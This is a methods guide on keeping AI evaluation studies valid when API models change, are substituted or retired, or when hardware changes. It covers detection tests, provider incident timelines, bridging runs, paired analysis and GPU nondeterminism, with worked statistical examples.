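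The test's results depend heavily on its list of legitimate configurations. When the list left out repetition penalties, the test flagged the model developer's own endpoint 27% of the time. In the same short-answer experiments, adapted versions of the MMD and rank tests never detected a 10% substitution, but Mei and colleagues made those adaptations themselves and were proposing a competing method.

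A safety team may want to tolerate less change than API-TAIL does. A host may legitimately change its default system prompt, but doing so in the middle of the compliance experiment could change the refusal rate. The team needs to know whether the service has changed since the first day, even if both versions are legitimate.

### What remains possible for a closed model

Without the weights, the team can compare the API's current answers with its earlier ones, as Gao and colleagues suggest for tracking an API over time. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheap way to collect these answers, designed to test companies that resell access to other firms' models. The tester repeatedly asks the model for a simple choice, such as a number, letter or colour from a list. Models differ in which options they choose most often, so the pattern of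 choices works as a fingerprint.

The test uses five questions and 250 requests. Miao and colleagues estimated its price for four models at between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents. It had high detection rates across 240 pairings of 16 models, some of them closed. The compliance team could record a fingerprint from the provider's own API on the first day and compare later fingerprints with it. A change of settings can also trigger an alarm, so the team has to keep its own settings fixed.

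| Method | Needs the weights? | Needs token probabilities from the API? | Use on a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check prompts | No | No | Yes |
| Border inputs (Chauvin and colleagues) | No | No | Yes, if the API accepts a very low temperature |
| MMD test (Gao and colleagues) | Only to compare an API with published weights | No | Yes, against earlier answers |
| Rank test (Zhu and colleagues) | Yes | No | No |
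| API-TAIL (Mei and colleagues) | Yes | No | No |
| Comparison of token probabilities (Cai and colleagues) | Yes, to verify the model's identity | Yes | Only against earlier values |
| Fingerprint of simple choices (Miao and colleagues) | No | No | Yes, against a trusted endpoint or earlier answers |

Most of these methods can detect a change in a closed model, but none can prove that the first-day model was the one the provider named. The provider could supply better evidence by running the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can certify which software and weights it is using. Cai and colleagues measured a loss of less than 3% in total output with 64 simultaneous requests to a small model, so speed need not be a serious obstacle, but providers would still have to offer the service.

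### Faults that Anthropic documented

Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem described two faults besides the misrouted requests. In April 2026 the company published another account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, about three changes to Claude Code, its programming assistant. The changes also affected the company's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, and its Cowork product, but not the API.

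| Began | Ended | Affected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2025 | Fix deployed from 4 September, complete by 18 September | Sonnet 4 | Some requests went to the wrong servers |
| 25 August 2025 | 28 August for Opus 4 and 4.1; 2 September for Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own API | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code |
| 25 or 26 August 2025 (the postmortem gives both) | 4 September for Haiku 3.5; 12 September for Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | The software sometimes dropped the most probable next token |
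| 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Default reasoning effort fell from high to medium |
| 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | Claude Code with the same models | A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | Claude Code with the same models and Opus 4.7 | A new system prompt limited the length of answers |

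The misrouting would at first have affected only two or three of the 300 check prompts, and about 48 in the worst hour. Refusals would have fallen by seven points only if the wrong servers had turned about half of the refusals among those 48 into other answers. Neither account reports an effect on refusals, so a safety study may have been largely unaffected, but nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that.

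The stray characters would have been easier to catch. If a fault affects 1% of answers, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one faulty answer. Thai letters should almost never appear in an English answer, so even one is worth investigating. The team can add automatic counts of unexpected scripts, empty answers and broken code to its daily check at no extra cost.

Anthropic says its own tests missed the 2025 faults partly because its evaluations were noisy and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The dropped-token bug also depended on unrelated factors, such as which operations had run before, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. In 2026 Anthropic's evaluations again failed to reproduce the problems at first. After the company removed individual lines of the system prompt and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop caused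 by the length limit.

Provider notices often arrive too late to protect a running study. Anthropic published its 2025 postmortem 43 days after the first fault began. *Model output quality* (2025), the incident record on Anthropic's status page, added Opus 3 to the affected models only on 12 September, more than two weeks after the fault began. Some notices do give precise times, such as one quoted by the software developer Simon Willison that dated a fault in Opus 4.1 from 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 UTC on 28 August. A team with exact timestamps in its logs could have identified every call it made in those 56.5 hours.

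### After an alarm

When a check fails, the team should stop sending test requests in both conditions and save all raw responses. It should then rule out causes on its own side, such as a library update or a missing space. The provider's changelog and status page may also explain the failure.

The team then repeats the full check. If it fails again, chance is an unlikely explanation. A normal result is harder to interpret, because the first alarm may have been false or the fault may have been temporary. The team should repeat the check at several times of day and treat the period around the alarm as suspect until it can explain the alarm.

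The team can date the change more easily if it spreads its check prompts through the day. Sending twelve or thirteen an hour costs the same as sending 300 at once and also covers the busiest hours. One hour's prompts are too few for a reliable test, but after an alarm the team can look back to find when the answers shifted.

When a daily check fails, the change may have come before the last normal result, because a check can miss a change. If each check has an 80% chance of catching it, one check will miss it 20% of the time, and two in a row will miss it about 4% of the time. A cautious rule is to mark every call since the second-last normal check. For example, if the check fails at 09:00 on 12 March after normal results on 10 and 11 March, the team marks all calls from 09:00 on 10 March. If the provider later publishes exact times for the change, the team can add a second set of marks but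 should keep the first.

The team has to mark the calls before anyone looks at their outcomes, or it could choose a period that removes inconvenient answers. Whoever marks them should see only timestamps, model names and request numbers. The marking rule applies equally to both conditions, and the team should register it before the study. The team publishes a hash of the completed list before opening the judge's labels.

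## Replacing a model in the middle of a study

When a provider retires or alters a model halfway through the compliance experiment, the team has to decide what to do with the data it has and what to collect next. A registered substitution clause settles this in advance, but the team still has to choose what to put in it. There are five main options:

| Option | Cost | Claim it preserves | Main weakness |
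|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and report what is finished | No new requests, but a wider interval | The effect on the old model | Works only if the finished requests ran in both conditions |
| Rerun every condition on the new model | The whole experiment again | The effect on the new model | The old model's results become background |
| Run both models on the same items | Up to twice the planned requests | The effect on each model, and how far the two effects differ | The old model may disappear before the run is complete |
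| Analyse the two periods separately | No extra requests, but less data behind each estimate | The effect on each model, less precisely | Needs both conditions in both periods |
| Drop the model | The requests already spent on it | The effect on the study's other models | The team may be tempted to drop a model with awkward results |

Stopping early because the provider shuts down the model makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it, since the shutdown date doesn't depend on what the team has found. Stopping because the numbers look good is a much bigger problem because it does bias the result.

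Rerunning everything is often simplest because short requests are cheap. For *When the Harness Decides Success*, a preprint on software that manages what an AI agent remembers, Lencevicius (2026) spent about $130 repeating a test of short scripted episodes with a second company's model. Longer tasks cost far more per run. In the same study, 21 runs of an agent playing computer games cost about $508.

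Once the old model's shutdown is announced, the team should use any time left to collect that model's answers, because it can usually collect the new model's later.

### A worked example

Suppose the team runs a larger version of the compliance experiment, with 600 requests per condition. It finishes the condition without the safety paragraph on the old model, which complies with 12% of the requests. The provider then replaces the model. The team runs the other condition on the new model, which complies with 6%. The apparent effect is 6 points, with a standard error of:

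√(0.12 × 0.88 / 600 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 600) = 1.64 points

The 95% interval runs from about 2.8 to 9.2 points, so the paragraph appears to work. The team then does a bridging run, in which the new model receives the same 600 requests without the paragraph:

| | Without the paragraph | With the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 12% (72 of 600) | Not measured |
| New model | 7% (42 of 600) | 6% (36 of 600) |

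On the new model, the paragraph lowers compliance by only 1 point, with an interval from about −1.8 to 3.8 points. The change of model accounts for the other 5 points. The team still can't conclude that the paragraph is useless, because the interval includes an effect of 3.5 points, which would halve the new model's compliance.

The team could also reach the 1-point figure by subtracting the 5-point model shift from the 6-point apparent effect. That looks like a correction that recovers the effect the study set out to measure, but the algebra shows otherwise:

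[R(old, without) − R(new, with)] − [R(old, without) − R(new, without)] = R(new, without) − R(new, with)

The old model's results cancel, leaving the effect on the new model. As a statement about the new model, the 1 point needs no further assumption. If the team presents it as the effect on the old model, it assumes that the paragraph works equally on both. It is then claiming that the old model would have complied with 11% of the requests with the paragraph, five points more than the new one. Other assumptions fit the data just as well:

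| Assumption about the old model | Its compliance with the paragraph | Effect on the old model |
|---|---|---|
| The paragraph removes the same number of points | 11% | 1 point |
| The paragraph removes the same share, one seventh | 10.3% | 1.7 points |
| The new model's training already taught it what the paragraph says, and the old model needed to be told | Perhaps 6% | 6 points |

The team can tell these apart only by running the old model with the paragraph, so it should have done that run first if it had any notice. Even with all four cells filled, 600 requests per cell would measure the difference between the two effects only to within four or five points either way, which is too imprecise to show that the effects are equal within the three-point margin.

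A small bridging run saves little and can leave the direction of the effect unclear. If the team had sent only 100 requests to the new model without the paragraph and again found 7% compliance, the interval for the effect would have run from about −4.3 to 6.3 percentage points.

Showing that the two models themselves are equivalent takes even more data. If both had a true compliance rate of 12%, the team would need about 2,000 requests per model for an 80% chance of showing that their rates differ by less than three percentage points. Comparing their answers request by request would reduce this to about 950, if the two models' answers are labeled differently on 10% of requests.

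### Pairing and complete blocks

The intervals in the example treat the two conditions as separate samples, although both used the same 600 requests. Pairing makes use of that. Suppose that on the new model, 27 requests got a harmful answer in both conditions, 15 only without the paragraph and 9 only with it. The effect and its standard error are then:

effect = (15 − 9) / 600 = 1 point

standard error = √(15 + 9 − 6² / 600) / 600 = 0.8 points

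The interval narrows to between −0.6 and 2.6 because requests that get the same label in both conditions drop out of the comparison. This removes much of the noise caused by some requests being harder to refuse than others.

Pairing needs complete blocks, meaning that each request is run in every condition on the same model. In *Signed but Not Safe*, a preprint on AI agents that pass a user's requirements to one another, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran every task through every combination of method and attack they tested on a given model. They also calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks instead of single answers, because answers to the same task tend to be similar.

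The order in which a team sends its requests determines how many blocks are complete when the model changes. In the worked example, the team finished one condition before starting the other, so it had 600 answers from the old model but no complete blocks. If it had sent each request in both conditions before sending the next, the same 600 answers would have made 300 complete blocks. The new model could then have answered the other 300 requests in both conditions, giving the team an estimate for each model, with intervals about 1.4 times as wide as those from 600 blocks.

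The team can also average the two estimates, but the average may describe neither model well. Chen, Zhu and colleagues report a pooled effect of 52.8 points for two models, with an effect of 36.1 points on one and about 69 on the other.

### Old controls for new treatments

Medical statisticians have the same problem in platform trials, which add and drop treatments over several years while sharing one control group. *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* distinguishes control patients who joined while the trial was also offering the new treatment (concurrent controls) from those who joined earlier (non-concurrent controls). Pooling the two groups can bias the comparison with the new treatment if the patients, the standard of care or outside conditions changed between the two periods.

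Researchers are tempted to use the old controls because they add statistical power. *Developing generic templates to shape the future* explains that the later a treatment enters the trial, the more old controls there are. The paper also lists changes in how a trial assesses its outcome as a source of bias. In an AI experiment, a new judge model would be such a change.

All 600 controls in the worked example were non-concurrent, because every untreated answer came from the old model and every treated one from the new. Conditions in clinical trials often change gradually, but a provider can replace a model overnight, so even controls from the previous day may be out of date.

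Statisticians have developed corrections for time trends. *Optimal allocation strategies in platform trials with continuous endpoints* describes regressions with a term for each period of the trial, where a new period starts whenever the share of patients going to each group changes. In *Two approaches to analyze platform trials incorporating non-concurrent controls*, Bofill Roig, König and colleagues (2022) discuss two methods that estimate the time trend from all the treatment groups and use it to adjust the old controls.

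Suppose the team tests a short safety paragraph and adds a long one after the model changes:

| | No paragraph | Short paragraph | Long paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 12% | 9% | Not run |
| New model | Not run | 5% | 4% |

Comparing the long paragraph with the old controls gives an effect of 8 points. With the short paragraph, compliance was 4 points lower on the new model, so the correction lowers the control figure from 12% to 8% and the effect to 4 points. The correction is right only if changing the model lowers compliance by the same amount with and without the short paragraph. The regression can't test that assumption because it has four coefficients (a baseline, two paragraphs and the new model) and four measured rates, so it fits perfectly whether the assumption is true or false.

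Researchers running a clinical trial can't recruit last year's patients for a treatment that didn't exist then, and new control patients are expensive. But the compliance team can send 600 requests without a paragraph to the new model in an afternoon, so it has little reason to rely on a correction.

Old controls are safer to reuse when the team runs the model itself. When Chen, Zhu and colleagues added a new kind of attack to their study, they reused the no-attack figures from earlier runs. Their main model, Qwen3-8B, was a pinned snapshot on their own machine, so the provider could not have changed it between runs.

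Lencevicius had less protection in an experiment with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which has no dated snapshot. It measured how an agent's average score in four games changed with its harness:

| Harness | When it ran | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Drops the oldest turns; invites the model to take notes | Earlier | 9.2 |
| Summarises old turns; invites notes | Later | 63.1 |
| Summarises old turns; no invitation | Later | 36.3 |
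| Summarises old turns and returns the model's own reasoning; no invitation | Earlier | 71.8 |

If Google had changed the model between the two rounds and raised every later score by ten points, the benefit of summaries would look ten points too large and the benefit of returning the reasoning would look ten points too small. The gap between the first and last rows would be unaffected, because both ran in the earlier round. There is no sign that this happened, but Lencevicius lists the timing as a limitation. Running all four harnesses on one game before starting the next would have reduced the risk at no extra cost.

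### A change of measuring model in "Frontier Lag"

Researchers also replace models by choice, for example to save money. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited whether published AI evaluations test outdated models. They had registered OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini to extract details from the papers' abstracts, but switched to DeepSeek V4 Flash at its highest reasoning setting, partly because it cost about 7% as much per token. They used DeepSeek for all 112,303 records, so the extracted data came from a single model. The switch still left open whether DeepSeek extracted the details as accurately as gpt-5.4-mini would have.

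To find out, they compared both models with labels from two human coders. A language model had settled the coders' disagreements under the direction of one of them. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

| What the model had to extract | gpt-5.4-mini | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's field | 0.852 | 0.830 |
| The main model that the paper tested | 0.552 | 0.556 |
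| Whether the paper compared AI with humans | 0.807 | 0.792 |
| How favourable the conclusion was | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| Whether the conclusion was about AI in general | 0.476 | 0.719 |

The new model was much better at the last task and about equal on the others. This is good evidence for the switch, but the test used only papers that the original classifier had already accepted, so it can't show how many relevant papers either model would miss.

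In a second, less reassuring test, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro read 150 papers alongside DeepSeek's model. The registered minimum was a kappa of 0.65 between each pair of models on questions of judgement. DeepSeek's model reached 0.709 with Opus but only 0.528 with Gemini on whether a conclusion was about AI in general. It reached 0.412 with Opus on whether a paper belonged in the audit.

The three models also named the same main model in 79.2% of cases, just below the registered minimum of 80%. The plan required Gringras and Salahshoor to halt the extraction at that point and find the cause, and they report that they did not. The switch probably didn't cause the shortfall, since the original three models, including gpt-5.4-mini, agreed in 79.0% of cases.

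Kappa measures how often two readers agree, but not whether their disagreements push a result up or down. A team that replaces its measuring model should therefore also calculate its main results with both models on the same sample. This comparison will show, for example, whether the old model accepts more papers about outdated systems than the new one.

### A deferred model in "Signed but Not Safe"

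Chen, Zhu and colleagues wanted to know whether a cryptographic signature on a list of the user's requirements would stop an attacker from changing the list as it passed between agents. On 17 October 2026 they registered two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Three days later, before any model had run, they postponed Llama because of scheduling. This deviated from their registered plan, whose rules for shrinking the study never removed Llama entirely.

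On 21 October, when they already knew the Qwen results, they restored Llama and then replaced it with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, before sending a request to either model. They replaced Llama because it had produced endless loops and cut-off answers in their other studies. In November they added Google's gemma-4-12b on the same terms.

They had no results from Llama or gpt-oss-20b on these tasks, so they could not have picked the one that agreed better with Qwen. But they knew which result they hoped to repeat, and choosing a model for its reliability can make a method look more widely useful than it is.

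The results suggest that replacing the model did not make the study's results look better. Signed lists reduced harmful decisions under attack by 60.4 points on Qwen and, in a smaller set of attacks, by 36.1 points on gpt-oss-20b. With signed lists, gpt-oss-20b's rate of correct task completion was also 28.7 points lower than with ordinary structured messages.

A replacement model should have to pass the same entry test as the model it replaces. The researchers had required that Qwen's failure rate at writing the list be no more than 10% in a pilot. They ran no pilot for gpt-oss-20b, which failed in 22% of tasks in the main study. A pilot would have revealed this problem beforehand.

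They treated a second OpenAI model, the closed GPT-5.6-luna, differently. They added it before any model had run, gave it only 12 tasks and labelled it exploratory from the start, so they did not use its results in any hypothesis test.

### Dropped runs in "When the Harness Decides Success"

Lencevicius also tested whether an agent can cope when its harness deletes a fact that it will need later. The plan included two OpenAI models. On 9 October 2026, after a review of costs, Lencevicius dropped the main runs for the second model, although that model had already met the thresholds of a preliminary check. By then the results for two of the game harnesses were known.

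The researchers dropped the model after seeing results from the games, but before anyone had read the results of the memory test. Dropping a model after seeing results is usually a warning sign, but here the decision was unlikely to favour one answer in the memory test. It did leave the confirmatory claim dependent on a single model, gpt-6-luna.

Nine days later, Lencevicius registered a repeat on Claude Haiku 5.5, before seeing any of its output but after reading gpt-6-luna's results. The paper reports it as a replication and keeps it out of the confirmatory tests. With part of the history deleted, the two models succeeded as follows:

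| | gpt-6-luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could look the fact up again | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| The fact was gone for good | 15 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

The models' scores are similar, but when the fact was gone, gpt-6-luna almost always guessed one of the ten options, while Haiku never chose any. In many safety tests, the difference between guessing and declining to answer would matter more than the score, so a bridging run should compare how the models fail as well as how often.

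### Trials with human participants

Trials with human participants can easily outlast a model version. When a new model comes out, researchers can't rerun every condition on the same people, because someone who has spent eight weeks learning to grow cells is no longer a novice, and new participants are expensive.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that resembles making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025 and randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Four people with the models and five without completed the core sequence of tasks, which was the trial's main measure, and the difference was not significant.

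OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, two weeks before the trial ended. Two features of the design limit the damage from such a release. Hong and colleagues defined the treatment as access to the current leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and participants could switch between them freely. They also assigned all participants to their groups in a single batch, and both groups worked through the same eight weeks, so the controls were concurrent. The comparison between the groups therefore remains fair whether participants moved to a newer model in August or stayed with the older ones.

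The drawback is that the result applies to the models used over the summer as a group, not to any one version. Hong and colleagues recorded how much participants used each model, but participants chose which to use, so a comparison between models would also reflect who chose each one and for what task. The tasks also became available on different dates. A model added in August would have helped mainly with the tasks people were working on then, so its benefit could look like a difference between tasks.

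A trial that recruits people over many months needs another safeguard, such as randomising within short periods so that about half of those who join each month are controls. If the provider replaces the model in May, the researchers can compare treated participants with controls separately for people who joined before the change and people who joined after it. Before the trial starts, they should register how they will handle anyone whose participation spans a model change.

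A trial can also give every participant the same model version throughout, ideally an open model run on the researchers' own server. This works well for studying how people learn to use such tools, but less well for studying biological risk, because someone with bad intentions would use the best model available.

METR's research on programmers shows how better models can undermine even a randomised comparison. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. It began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, again deciding at random for each task whether the developer could use AI. METR (2026) announced in February that the new data were unreliable and that it would change the design.

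| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

More than the tools changed between the two studies in the top two rows, so comparing them doesn't show how much the tools improved. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the condition without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not measure time reliably when developers ran several AI agents at once.

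Random assignment can't correct for this, because developers choose which tasks to submit before the assignment happens. METR believes the missing tasks and people are those AI helps most, so the true speed-up is probably larger than the measured one. Going back to the tools of early 2025 would not have solved the problem either, because developers who use newer tools in the rest of their work would have had just as much reason to avoid the condition without AI.

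METR is considering several other designs. Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, might persuade more people to accept working without AI. Assigning each developer to one condition for all tasks would make developers less tempted to hold tasks back, but more people might then refuse to join, and the results would be less precise. METR could also give everyone the same fixed tasks. This would lose some realism, because developers would no longer be doing their own work, but METR could repeat the tasks with a new group and new controls each time the tools change.

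## Replacing hardware, number precision or serving software

A team that runs an open model itself can keep the weights for as long as it likes, but it may lose the machine. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most language models, can fail, or a rental company can switch off a server. The team then has to continue on another machine, perhaps with less memory or newer software. Many of the answers may change even though the weight files are the same, and even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token.

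### Why the same weights can give different answers

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Many models run in a 16-bit format called BF16, in which the next number above 1 is 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

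(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 0.0043 + 1 → 1.0078  
(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 → 1 + 0.0027 → 1

If the two small numbers are added together first, their sum is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If they are added to 1 one at a time, the result stays at 1 because each is less than half the gap. The gaps are much finer in the 32-bit format FP32, and both orders give the same result.

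A language model adds up thousands of products for almost every number it computes. The GPU splits each sum into pieces, adds the pieces in parallel and combines the results. The software chooses a small program for this job, called a kernel, based on the chip and the size of the calculation. Changing the chip or the batch size (the number of requests the GPU processes together) can therefore change the order of addition. Nvidia's GPUs also have special circuits for multiplying matrices. The rounding in these circuits differs between GPU generations and Nvidia does not document it, according to Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*.

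These differences are tiny, so they change the answer only where two tokens are almost tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, but in another run of the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The two outputs differed from that word on, and a long chain of reasoning can then reach a different conclusion.

Setting the temperature to 0 on a commercial API doesn't guarantee repeatable answers. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post that Willison (2025) quotes, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argues that this is mainly because the load on a server varies, and the batch size varies with it. The company disputes a common explanation, that parallel calculations finish in a random order, because a model usually contains no step in which that order matters. The team can't control how many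 other people are using the server, but it can send each request in both conditions close together in time, so that the load affects both about equally.

### How much the results can vary

Yuan and colleagues tested four open models at temperature 0 in twelve set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. The table shows the standard deviation across the set-ups for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons at length before answering, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which does not. AIME'24 and MATH500 are sets of maths problems.

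| Model and test | Accuracy, BF16 (points) | Accuracy, FP32 (points) | Answer length, BF16 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, AIME'24 | 9.15 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek, MATH500 | 1.04 | 0.12 | 2,774 |
| Llama, AIME'24 | 1.92 | 0 | 119 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 124 |

Twelve results with a standard deviation of 9.15 points must span at least 17 points from best to worst. But AIME'24 has only 30 problems, and the share of heads in 30 coin tosses also has a standard deviation of about 9 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's accuracy varied by about one point. The large figure therefore reflects the size of the test as much as the hardware. Answer length varied a lot on both tests, which matters for studies of how much a model reasons before it acts.

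Yuan and colleagues did not measure refusals, but their advice still applies to the compliance experiment. They recommend sampling several answers to each request and reporting error bars, or using FP32 if there will be only one run at temperature 0. They also offer a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32. According to Cooper and colleagues, it reduced the share of problems with diverging answers to under 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32.

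### Making the calculation repeatable

To solve this, Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add up the numbers for a request in the same order however many other requests are in the batch. It published the code, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source serving program, adopted it. The vLLM mode that Xu and Chen used works on the same principle. Thinking Machines Lab's kernels made matrix multiplication about 20% slower, and they don't guarantee the same answers on a different type of GPU.

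LLM-42, a later system that Cooper and colleagues describe, generates text in the usual fast way, periodically checks it against a repeatable calculation and goes back if the two disagree. It also works only within one type of GPU. Cooper and colleagues' own system, ReproFuse, adds numbers in the same order on every chip and avoids the circuits with undocumented rounding. In seven test calculations, it produced bit-for-bit identical results on three generations of Nvidia GPU, while LayerCast did so in none of them. ReproFuse covers only the linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic, so other parts of the model could still differ between chips.

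Restarting the software can also change the order of addition, because some programs time several kernels at startup and keep the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues repeated this kind of timing search on the same GPU, it picked a different configuration for one of nine calculations.

Some differences between machines come from the prompt rather than from arithmetic. The chat template of Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the system prompt. When Cooper and colleagues' tests ran past midnight, the GPUs received different prompts, and up to 37.6% of prompts appeared to show a difference between GPUs that was due to the date change. They then set the date to a constant value. Comparing the saved token sequences would reveal this kind of difference.

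### A replacement GPU of the same type

Xu and Chen ran their second study on a rented Nvidia RTX PRO 6000. On 8 October 2026 their account balance ran out, and the rental platform shut down the machine. They copied its disk to another host with the same type of GPU. They had already finished the main set of test runs for their largest model, Qwen3-14B, on the old GPU, and they did all the other test runs on the new one.

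They had registered a rule for a change of GPU. For each of their three models, they repeated the check that answers did not depend on batch size, then reran 900 calls. All 2,700 answers matched the originals token for token. The calls came from the replication partition, so rerunning them did not reveal any test results early. They also discarded an evaluation that the shutdown had interrupted and reran it from the start.

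If none of 900 randomly chosen calls differs, the true share of differing calls is probably below 3/900, or about 0.3%. That is good evidence that this swap did not matter, but the result depends on both the batch-invariant software and the matching GPUs.

The machine was also missing a file that listed rows to exclude from the analysis. Xu and Chen's program stopped when it could not find the file, so they copied it over by hand and checked its hash. After any move to a new machine, it makes sense to check every file against the manifest before sending any requests.

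Changing the type of GPU can change a model's output. In a separate comparison, Xu and Chen ran their small model of the biology of ageing on an RTX 5090 in the first study and on an RTX PRO 6000 in the second. The two cards have the same chip architecture, and the software and requests were identical, but 58% of the token sequences differed.

All nine verdicts that Xu and Chen recomputed stayed the same on both the replication and test partitions, and accuracy changed by at most one percentage point in any configuration. Of 54 confidence intervals for the change in accuracy, two excluded zero, which is about what chance would produce. However, the comparison covers only one model and does not include ten other registered verdicts for that model.

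### A failed GPU in an experiment on pricing agents

Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) had to move to a different generation of GPU in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, which tested whether automated pricing agents learn to charge more if they keep meeting the same competitor. They crossed this factor (same or changing competitors) with two others and ran each of the eight combinations once in each of five blocks, for 40 runs in all.

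After they had registered the study, a GPU in their original machine failed. They moved blocks 3 to 5 to a rented GPU of another generation and recorded the change as an amendment, before reading any data. Each block stayed whole, so all eight of its runs used the same hardware. Write *F* for the effect of keeping the same competitor and *h* for any amount by which the machine raises or lowers the outcome in a block:

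(baseline + *F* + *h*) − (baseline + *h*) = *F*

The machine's contribution cancels as long as it is the same for every run in the block.

Block 2 was a harder case because three of its eight runs had already finished on the old machine, all with agents that kept the same competitor. Finishing the block on the new machine would have put the one remaining run of that kind there, along with all four runs with changing competitors. If the new machine lowered every outcome by 0.10, the average would fall by 0.025 for agents with the same competitor and by 0.10 for the others, so the measured effect in that block would be 0.075 too large.

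Arslan and colleagues therefore reran the whole of block 2 on the new machine. They had another reason to do so, since their launch script had left out a setting for the random seeds. They kept the three original runs as exploratory data, which allows a rough comparison of the machines:

| Run | Profit level, old machine | Profit level, new machine | Punishment score, old machine | Punishment score, new machine |
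|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.629 | 0.595 | +0.44 | −2.78 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.708 | +1.97 | +0.12 |
| 3 | 0.562 | 0.558 | 0 | 0 |

The study's main outcome was the profit level, which is 0 if the agents compete fully and 1 if they earn as much as a monopoly. It differed by less than 0.035 between machines. The punishment score, a secondary outcome, measures how strongly an agent reacts when its competitor cuts prices. It changed sign in one run, and in the third run it had to be zero because the agents could not see each other's prices. The random seeds also differed, so the hardware may not be the cause. Checking only the main outcome would have missed the instability in the punishment score.

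The main result does not depend on the move. Keeping the same competitor raised the profit level by 0.27 on average, and the effect was positive in all twenty pairs of runs, four on the old machine and sixteen on the new one.

### Choosing a check for new hardware

The compliance team should find out whether its set-up gives repeatable answers before it needs to replace anything. It can send the same few hundred requests twice, with a different batch size each time, and compare the output tokens. If all the tokens match, the team can require an exact match from a replacement GPU of the same type. This check takes little compute and is very sensitive, and a single mismatch is a reason to investigate.

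Requiring an exact match is too strict when the study moves to a different type of GPU or uses software that doesn't give repeatable answers. Xu and Chen's small model would have failed that requirement on more than half of its calls, although their conclusions stayed the same. The team needs an equivalence test instead, which checks whether the change in the study's own outcome is smaller than a registered margin. The usual version uses two one-sided tests at the 5% level. The new setup passes if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

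Suppose the team sends the same requests to both GPUs and uses a margin of three percentage points. The table shows one possible result from a small check and another from a larger check.

| | 100 requests | 600 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer only on the old GPU | 3 | 14 |
| Harmful answer only on the new GPU | 1 | 10 |
| Difference in compliance | 2.0 points | 0.7 points |
| 95% interval | −1.9 to 5.9 | −0.9 to 2.3 |
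| 90% interval | −1.3 to 5.3 | −0.7 to 2.0 |
| Significant difference? | No | No |
| Equivalent within three points? | Not shown | Yes |

Neither check finds a significant difference, but the small one can't rule out a shift of five points. A team that accepted "no significant difference" as a pass would have an incentive to run the smallest check it could, because a check with a tiny sample almost never detects a difference.

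The table compares compliance in one condition, but the experiment measures the effect of the safety paragraph. If the new GPU raises compliance by the same amount with and without the paragraph, the effect is unchanged. To test this, the team has to run both conditions on both machines, as in a bridging run between two models. If 4% of labels change in each condition and the true effects are equal, 600 requests give the team only about a two-thirds chance of showing that the two effects differ by less than three points. The team would need about 760 requests for an 80% chance.

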